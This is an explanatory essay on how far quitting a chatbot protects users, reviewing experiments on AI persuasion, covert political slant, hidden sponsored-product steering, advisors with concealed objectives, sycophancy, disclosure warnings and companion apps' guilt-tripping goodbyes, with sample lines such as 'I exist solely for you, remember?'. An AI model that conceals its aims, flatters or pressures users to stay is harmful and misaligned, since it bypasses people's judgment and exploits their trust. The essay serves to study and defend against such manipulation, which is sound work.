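# How far disengagement protects users against persuasive or manipulative AI systems

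## What must happen for leaving to protect a user?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most people know them as general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which one person may use for dozens of unrelated tasks. Companies also sell companion apps, such as Replika or Character.AI, as a friend, partner or confidant. Both kinds can change what their users think and do. A common reply to worries about this is that a user who dislikes what a chatbot is doing can stop using it.

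Whether that reply works depends partly on the kind of influence. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves intent out of the definition. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which nobody at Google had planned. Much persuasion is also legitimate, and democratic politics depends on it.

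Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example through guilt, deception or hidden intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. A manipulated user may therefore have an excellent reason to leave and not know it, whereas someone who has weighed an argument and accepted it has no particular reason to go.

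Disengagement, or simply leaving or exit, can happen at three levels:

- Ending a conversation. A user asks an assistant which phone to buy, sees it circling back to one brand, and closes the chat.
- Quitting a product. A user cancels a Replika subscription and deletes the app (and perhaps opens a rival the same evening).
- Abstaining from AI altogether. A user stops consulting chatbots and asks colleagues or a pharmacist instead.

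Each level leaves some exposure. A fresh chat with the same product may have the same hidden aim, and a rival company may have the same incentives. Even people who avoid AI can still be reached. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that political campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

### The case for relying on exit

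There is a good case that leaving can protect users, partly because they decide when to open and close a chatbot. This makes a chatbot easier to get away from than a canvasser at the door.

Attention is also scarce. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats political persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Laboratory studies usually skip the first step by paying people to sit through the message. Chen and colleagues tested it outside the laboratory with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) got as far as making two statements.

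In the same work, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were talking to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that seven newer models shift attitudes more than campaign advertisements do, and Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But even these models can only persuade people who engage with them. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durable change in public opinion will remain difficult at scale.

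All this is reassuring about a campaign that has to find strangers, but much less so about an assistant that people already open every day, because the "receive" step is over before any persuasion starts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had no trouble recruiting 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. These people used it mostly for practical tasks, not politics, but they were already giving it their attention. Scarce attention mainly limits how many people start a conversation, which is different from protecting those already in one.

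Another argument is that users who leave help those who stay, because a company whose chatbot annoys people loses users and revenue. The economist Albert Hirschman developed the general theory in a 1970 book about declining firms and organizations. Unhappy customers can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice), and either response can push the firm to improve. Exit looked easier because the customer doesn't have to argue with anyone.

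In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay first published in 1974 that shares its main title with his earlier book, Hirschman (1980) admits that he "took the costlessness of exit too much for granted". His example is a firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again if it switched. He thought such costs were least visible in consumer purchases. Chatbots may be an exception, because a user who has spent a year explaining their job to an assistant, or their divorce to a companion, seems to be in a similar position to Hirschman's firm.

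Ignorance is the more serious difficulty. Drawing on other economists, Hirschman contrasts oranges, where buyers are experts in what they like, with day care for small children, where parents struggle to judge the quality. When the seller knows far more than the buyer, he argues, neither leaving nor complaining is likely to protect the buyer adequately, and the answer seems to be public intervention or sellers policing themselves. Advice from a chatbot is closer to day care, because users struggle to judge its quality. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) with how much people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

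Hirschman also describes customers who drift back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none learns that anything is wrong. If every assistant flattered its users to about the same degree, switching between them would likewise not alert developers to the problem.

The risk of losing users deters companies only from practices that drive users away, and manipulation that users enjoy does not. A company worried about losing customers can make its product harder to put down instead of improving it. Burtell and Woodside cite the Chinese companion chatbot Xiaoice, which its developers explicitly optimized for the number of conversational turns per session. According to an in-house study, it reached 23, compared with nine in text conversations between humans. Some companion apps even use manipulative farewells, which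 are replies to a goodbye that use guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies one type that makes users feel they are leaving too soon.

### The chain of conditions

Hirschman's main question was whether exit repairs the firm. The user's question is whether leaving will spare them harm, and for that several things have to go right in order. The user must notice the influence (N), decide to leave (D), actually manage to leave (L) and then stay away (S). Some of the harm must also still be avoidable by then. Writing I for being under the influence in the first place, and *a* for the avoidable share of the harm, the protection that leaving gives is

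$$\text{protection} = P(N \mid I) \times P(D \mid N) \times P(L \mid D) \times P(S \mid L) \times a$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D | N) is the probability that a user who has noticed decides to leave. Each step requires all the earlier ones. The result is the share of the total harm that leaving prevents.

Users can complete one step toward leaving without completing the others, so a single number for "can leave" would hide where they get stuck. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers recognized that they were overusing chatbots, while others wanted to disengage and struggled to do it. Smith and colleagues had people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and gave about half of them on-screen warnings that named its tactics. The warnings reduced the shift in people's beliefs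 by 78%. Yet about 40% of the messages sent by the warned group showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. How many people would have left is unknown, because the study required everyone to send at least seven messages.

An example with invented numbers shows what the multiplication does. Suppose an assistant nudges 100 users towards overpriced financial products. Seventy notice. Of those, 70% decide to leave, which makes 49. Of those, 80% manage it, which makes about 39, and 70% of the leavers stay away, which makes about 27. Suppose finally that 60% of the loss still lies ahead when they go. Then

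$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.16$$

No single step looks alarming, yet about five-sixths of the harm still gets through. A cancel button that worked for everyone who decided to leave would raise the protection only from 16% to 21%. For leaving to prevent half the harm, each of the five factors would have to be about 0.87 if all were equal.

The formula is crude and can err in both directions. It leaves out people who quit from boredom without noticing any attempt to influence them, though boredom protects them just as well. It also ignores users who stay but aren't persuaded. Someone who quits for a month and then returns counts as a failure, although the month away presumably gave some protection.

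On the other hand, the average chance of leaving overstates how much leaving protects users if those who suffer most are least able to leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the users are casual, suffer one unit of harm each and have a 60% chance of completing all four steps. The other half are heavy users who suffer nine units each and have a 10% chance. The average chance of leaving is 35%, but even if leaving averted all of a leaver's harm, it would prevent only 15% of the total, because most of the harm falls on people who stay.

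### What is still avoidable at the moment of leaving

The factor *a* varies widely between harms. Leaving protects most against lost time, which accrues by the minute, so a user who leaves halfway through saves the other half.

Leaving does not reverse a change of opinion that has already happened, though time can reverse much of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Leaving does prevent the next conversation, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The effect can also fade too slowly to help. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, more than half of the chatbot's immediate effect remained five weeks later, and an election could easily take place in that time.

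Leaving protects a user from a bad purchase mainly if they leave before paying. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a benign version of this, in which an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. After conversations with a median length of 10 minutes, people gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group did. About four and a half months later, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision, but people had already given the extra money.

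Dependence builds up with use and weakens several of the five factors at once. The longer a user takes to notice it, the more harm has already happened and the harder it probably is to leave and stay away. Treating the factors as independent is therefore a simplification, and for dependence it somewhat overstates how well leaving protects the user.

The share of harm that leaving can prevent varies most in a worsening crisis, such as a delusion or suicidal thinking that a chatbot feeds. It might be nearly all of the harm that matters if the user leaves early, and none if they leave late. Leaving can even make things worse if the chatbot was also supporting the person. *Understanding Teen Overreliance* relays expert warnings that abruptly removing these chatbots can harm teenagers who relied on them for daily support.

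### How researchers measure leaving

People who choose to quit a chatbot differ from those who continue, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of quitting. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random to quit or continue. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to quitting. A deactivation experiment is a randomized trial in which researchers pay some users to stop using a product for a set time and compare them with users who continue or stop only briefly. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned the ChatGPT users in their study to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

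Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) in the 14-day group relative to the one-day group. An SD measures how widely people differ on a scale, so it can be used to compare studies that used different questionnaires. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 SD would take a person of average loneliness from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than about 46%. The effect is real but small. The warnings that Smith and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.50 SD on the shift in beliefs, five times as large in these units.

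Economists put a price on leaving by asking people for their willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up a product for a stated time. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would abstain for $40 a week. This was a practical necessity, but it excluded anyone who would have demanded $200, and those people may find leaving hardest.

Compliance is the share of participants who did what the researchers assigned them to do. The study's software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, so it handled L and S in the chain for participants. Blocking is a good way to learn what happens when people stay away, but it reveals little about whether they would manage it alone.

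Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 of the 625 participants answered a follow-up survey, so attrition (the share who dropped out) was 29%. About 76% of the 14-day group replied, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the follow-up comparison between the groups would be biased, and no one can tell from the answers of those who stayed whether that happened.

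## Would a user know in time that there was reason to leave?

Leaving protects users from a manipulative chatbot only if they notice the manipulation before it changes what they believe or choose. Researchers have measured fairly well how quickly chatbots persuade people. They know less about how quickly people notice, and very little about whether those who notice would then leave.

### How fast persuasion works

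The strongest evidence on speed comes from experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against skilled human persuaders. In the three experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched each of them at random with an AI model, a human persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. After a text conversation, they rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

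Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary crowd workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The conversations took a median of 14 minutes.

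AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue back. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

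People could end the conversation after two exchanges, but they typically stayed for about six and a half with an AI and 4.7 with the practised debaters. Waiting for a human to type doesn't explain the difference, because people stayed for 6.4 exchanges with the slowed-down AI.

Participants were also willing to stay in the earlier and much larger experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), where 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. They had earned their fee after two exchanges, yet their conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

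The same project provides some indirect evidence of how much leaving early would help. Some participants read a single 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written message, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. So the message alone, which takes about a minute to read, had between 66% and 71% of the effect of a whole conversation. The comparison is imperfect because a stand-alone message makes a complete case and the opening of a conversation may not. But the average AI reply in the 2026 experiments was longer than that message, so someone who finds the second reply pushy and closes the chat may already have absorbed much of the argument.

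*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do, as well as on what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues, who draw on that work, say the actions included signing petitions and donating money. They add that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to act. A 13-point shift in opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will do something they cannot undo.

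These experiments also recruited people who had agreed to have such conversations. They were volunteers on a survey platform who earned about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. AI's advantage held in their first session too, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never opt in may respond differently. The results show how little time a willing listener has to notice the influence, but not how many people become willing listeners.

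### What remains after the user has gone

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. These people had, in a sense, already left, because the conversation was over and they were seeing no new arguments from the model. The result is therefore a rough measure of how much of the effect remains a month after a user leaves.

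The longer follow-up to the 2026 experiments, mentioned earlier, found about 14% of AI's effect still present after at least five months, and no detectable effect of human persuaders. If opinions kept losing the same share every month, much less would have survived. Even at the higher figure of 42% a month, five months would leave

$$0.42^5 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. The two projects used different models and different sets of issues, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small remainder lingers. Another experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, looked at how confident people were in their views. Conversations with AI could lower that confidence, and the reduction lasted for up to 21 days.

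Closing a chat does nothing to make its persuasive effect fade faster. The user still remembers the claims and hasn't been told which were false. A user who leaves and then reads a good rebuttal is better off than one who only leaves. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. But users would have to suspect that they needed a rebuttal before they went looking for one.

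### Covert argument over eight weeks

The main purpose of all these conversations was to persuade. An assistant with a hidden political slant might instead make occasional remarks over months. This slower approach might be more dangerous, because users would see no reason to stop using the assistant.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

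Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

A small average shift has several possible explanations. The policy may seldom have come up, people may have noticed the slant and discounted it, or a few sentences in the middle of a conversation about something else may be weak persuasion. The size of the shift doesn't show which of these explains it, so it is not evidence that people noticed the slant, let alone that they stopped using the chatbot because of it.

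The contrast is still fairly good news for users who rely on leaving to protect themselves. Covert argument, which gives them the least reason to leave, had little effect. Open persuasion had the strong effect, and outside an experiment, someone who doesn't want to hear arguments about economic policy can change the subject or close the window. Velez and colleagues similarly conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

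Much of this protection comes from users never starting a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, under 1% of the people who saw the advertisement took up the chat. If each of them had moved by 21 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would have been about 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so a campaign may gain more by reaching additional people than by making better arguments.

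Several commentators have concluded that the laboratory results are a poor guide to AI's influence in the world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models are very good at changing minds but thinks it may be harder to turn this into meaningful influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, we should expect to see it working, but that there is no evidence it does. This lack of evidence is a fair reason to question applying a 13-point effect to a whole electorate. It is weaker evidence against slow influence, because a shift of one point among an assistant's users would be very hard to spot from outside.

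The eight-week result covers only one economic policy, and an average can hide a minority who discuss politics with a chatbot every day. The bigger problem is that the limit on exposure depends on the topic. A chatbot can promote a view on economic policy only when the subject comes up, but a shopper who asks an assistant what to buy has already raised the subject.

### What users notice when an assistant steers them

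Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. To test how much an assistant could influence such choices, they built an online bookshop where 2,012 American e-book readers each picked one book, using either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five leading models. They marked a fifth of the products at random as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

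| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

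Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias score zero.

Listing sponsored books first made little difference to how many people chose one, but instructing the model to persuade nearly tripled the share. When the model persuaded without a label, 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias, and when it concealed that it was persuading, 14.6% did. People had trouble suspecting bias at all, but those who noticed it could usually identify the sponsored books (80% and 68% of the time, respectively).

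The researchers also asked about bias only after people had chosen, so the share who noticed in time to choose differently may have been even smaller. The worked example in the previous section assumed that 70% of users would notice. If only 22% did and the other numbers stayed the same, leaving would prevent about 5% of the harm instead of 16%.

The models' tactics help to explain why so few people noticed. The models praised sponsored books in superlatives almost every time. But the tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A shopper can discount a gushing recommendation. It is much harder to see that a rival book deserved a better description than it got, especially without having read either. Outright invention was rare. (The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are associations and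 don't prove which tactic did the work.)

Hiding the intent reduced the share of sponsored choices from 61% to 41%, because the model had to give up some of its more effective techniques, such as tailoring its pitch to the reader. A real company would accept that loss only if it feared detection, and it would have little reason to, since more than three-quarters of shoppers noticed nothing in the unlabelled version.

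The experiment is clearer evidence of steering than of harm. Since the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. When people could take $1 in place of their book, about a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups that had used a persuasive model, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Learning about the sponsorship therefore changed few decisions, but only a free e-book was at stake, so people had little to regret.

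Bad advice gives a better test. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI advisor about everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or handling a fight with a close friend. They rated their options before and after the consultation. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. Some advisors were neutral, some had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and some had that objective plus a set of established influence tactics.

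Preferences for the inferior option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Afterwards, 86.8% and 78.9% of people called the two misaligned advisors helpful in the financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. The gap of 11 to 19 points suggests that some people sensed a problem. Most did not, and they had no motive to leave an advisor they found helpful.

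People can think better of a chatbot that has misled them. In the conspiracy experiments, people the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did people it had argued out of one, and they reported greater trust in AI. A user who relied on such impressions would be more inclined to leave a model that corrected them than one that misled them.

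People may also be less on guard with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they assumed a chatbot's position was fixed.

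This finding didn't hold in an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, where AI was about equally persuasive whether or not people thought it was human. The subject may explain the difference, since few people care much about when to exercise. Still, users who don't argue back lose one chance to notice that an argument is bad.

### Do warnings make people leave?

If users rarely notice on their own that there is reason to leave, someone could tell them. The minimum would be to tell them that they are talking to a machine, which the European Union's AI Act has required of chatbot providers since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared that minimum with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying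 the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and a card that stated which position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal.

Without a notice, attitudes moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label they moved by 13.1 points, so the label did not reduce the shift. The label probably gave people no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. The card with the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

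A much vaguer warning had a similar proportional effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The warning was a four-sentence AI literacy lesson explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the lesson reduced belief change by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling some participants which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

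Participants who read a warning could leave only by abandoning the survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of conversation, Orchinik and Rand required three, and the trial by Smith and colleagues in the previous section required seven messages. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notices, 15 quit before the chat began. Ten of them had seen the card with the instructions and five had seen the plain AI label.

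In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people without a warning failed to finish, compared with 10.3% of those who read the general lesson and 11.6% of those who also learned which side the model would take. These differences could easily be due to chance, and people abandon online surveys for many reasons. In the first experiment, almost everyone finished, with or without the lesson.

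After two compulsory rounds, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could end the chat and go on to the final questions. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no notice (3.4 against 3.0) and spent more time in the conversation. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative than people who had seen only the AI label did, and reported arguing against it more. Many seem to have stayed to argue even though they had good reason to leave.

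The warnings therefore worked mainly by making it safer to stay in the conversation, but informed participants still moved by about six points, roughly what professional canvassers achieved in the experiments on human persuaders. Orchinik and Rand's lesson also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. They count this as an advantage because it preserves the benefits of chatbots, but it also means the lesson gave people little new reason to avoid the next conversation.

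People could behave differently outside a survey. Someone who isn't being paid to take part might close the chat as soon as they read on a card that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design cannot show how often that would happen. Measuring it would require a trial with a real product, a real warning and a close button that users could press without penalty.

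Warnings also don't work equally well on every subject. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with the labels, only about a third of that group's answers correctly identified the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the model was arguing.

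Another, simpler reason may be that putting people on guard helps more when they already have a position to defend, such as an opinion on housing policy. Someone who wants a good thriller has no such position and needs a recommendation from somewhere. If so, warnings will help least with the open-ended advice people turn to assistants for.

A warning did not detectably weaken persuasion in another trial, *Just the Facts* (2026), in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Among participants who knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. The data can't establish the hopeful reading that warnings protect people against slanted arguments and let sound ones through. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the uncertainty extended to a reduction of about 6 points, more than half of the unwarned effect. The warned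 participants were also told only that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas Orchinik and Rand's lesson stressed that the AI might be selective or wrong.

All these warnings depended on honest researchers who knew what the chatbot was doing. In ordinary use, the company that runs the chatbot has that knowledge, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company's disclosure can itself mislead. Users already scroll past many such notices, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to them.

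### Would anyone want to leave a flatterer?

A warning helps only if users would object to the behavior it describes. Sycophancy, which means flattery and undue agreement, could keep them from objecting. If people rate a flattering model more highly and want to use it again, they will stay even when they can see that it is flattering them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a chat with an ordinary model, or after a chat with a model the researchers had prompted to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic model.

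People found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again for a later decision. Their answers about using it again could affect which chatbot they got, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. On this evidence, a company that kept increasing the flattery would eventually drive users away, as the case for exit predicts.

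But the comparison covers only ordinary sycophancy and stronger forms of it. It does not show that people would prefer a blunter assistant to the ones they have, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users like. They also mention an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which agreement without flattery increased trust in AI. Users may dislike obvious fawning but still like a model that agrees with them more subtly, and so have no wish to leave.

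Switching products might not expose the problem either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that, on average, they were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment. Like Hirschman's drifting customers, someone who moves from one assistant to another will often find the new one about as agreeable, and may take its agreement as confirmation.

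How much this matters depends on how the agreement affects people, and the effects are milder than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that chatting with the AI would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Instead, it brought decisions closer together by 0.22 SD on average, apparently because the model supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version lost much of that benefit but still didn't make choices more extreme than when people decided alone. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models instructed to strengthen people's political views likewise showed no sign of doing so.

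However, these were short conversations about set tasks, and a chatbot may respond differently to a person who wants to hear that they were right. Conlon and Schwardmann describe work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI about a past conflict with someone they knew. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a model designed to avoid sycophancy. Some of the harm from such advice falls on the friend or partner, who is not in the conversation and so cannot end it.

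## What happens when a user tries to say goodbye?

Most people leave a chatbot by closing the app. But some say goodbye first, as they would to a person, so the chatbot can reply before they leave.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied these replies in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first searched three collections of conversations for 60 common sign-offs, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found goodbyes in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a recent wellness companion. The share was 11.8% in the third collection, which came from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, perhaps partly because they have more room for one, and the share passed 50% among very long ones.

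In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls a goodbye "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". Users who close the app without saying goodbye don't give this signal, which a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to act on.

### What companion apps reply

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye by having GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with an app, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six real apps, and two people sorted the 1,200 replies.

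PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. These five averaged 37.4%, while Flourish used none.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
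| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Curiosity hook | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm in the story | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

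Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so the researchers had expected it to behave differently. Its results show that a companion app can accept a goodbye without manipulating the user. They are weaker evidence that the business model explains the difference, because Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways.

The audit also does not establish that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the models' instructions, whether the models learned them in training, and whether developers know how common they are. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the possessiveness may have been part of a character's role.

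### How long the replies hold people

For the main experiment, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. They paid American adults $3 each to talk to it for 15 minutes. Participants then had to choose and send one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied by wishing them a calm and peaceful day or by using one of the five most common tactics. A prominent button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could press it or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

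The table gives the averages for the 1,161 people in this experiment. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 other people read a short goodbye exchange and rated their intention to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
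| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulative farewells boost engagement by "up to 14×". That figure compares 3.60 messages after a manipulative farewell with 0.23 after a neutral one, and it is so large mainly because almost nobody writes anything after a neutral goodbye. The curiosity hook added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, and the other tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds.

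How long users stayed varied widely around these averages. After the curiosity hook, the standard deviation was 109 seconds, which is more than the average. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, a minority probably stayed for several minutes while many left quickly.

Combining the audit with the experiment gives a rough idea of the everyday cost. The curiosity hook appeared in about 6% of all goodbyes on the five apps (15.5% of 37.4%), so on average it would add

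$$0.058 \times 82 \approx 5 \text{ seconds}$$

per goodbye. Doing the same for the other four tactics brings the total to about 16 seconds. Someone who said goodbye to a companion once a day would lose roughly an hour and a half a year. This assumes that the apps' own lines work as well as Jessie's, and that people neither get used to them nor become more susceptible. Even if the true figure were several times higher, lost time would be a minor harm for most users.

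### Why people stayed

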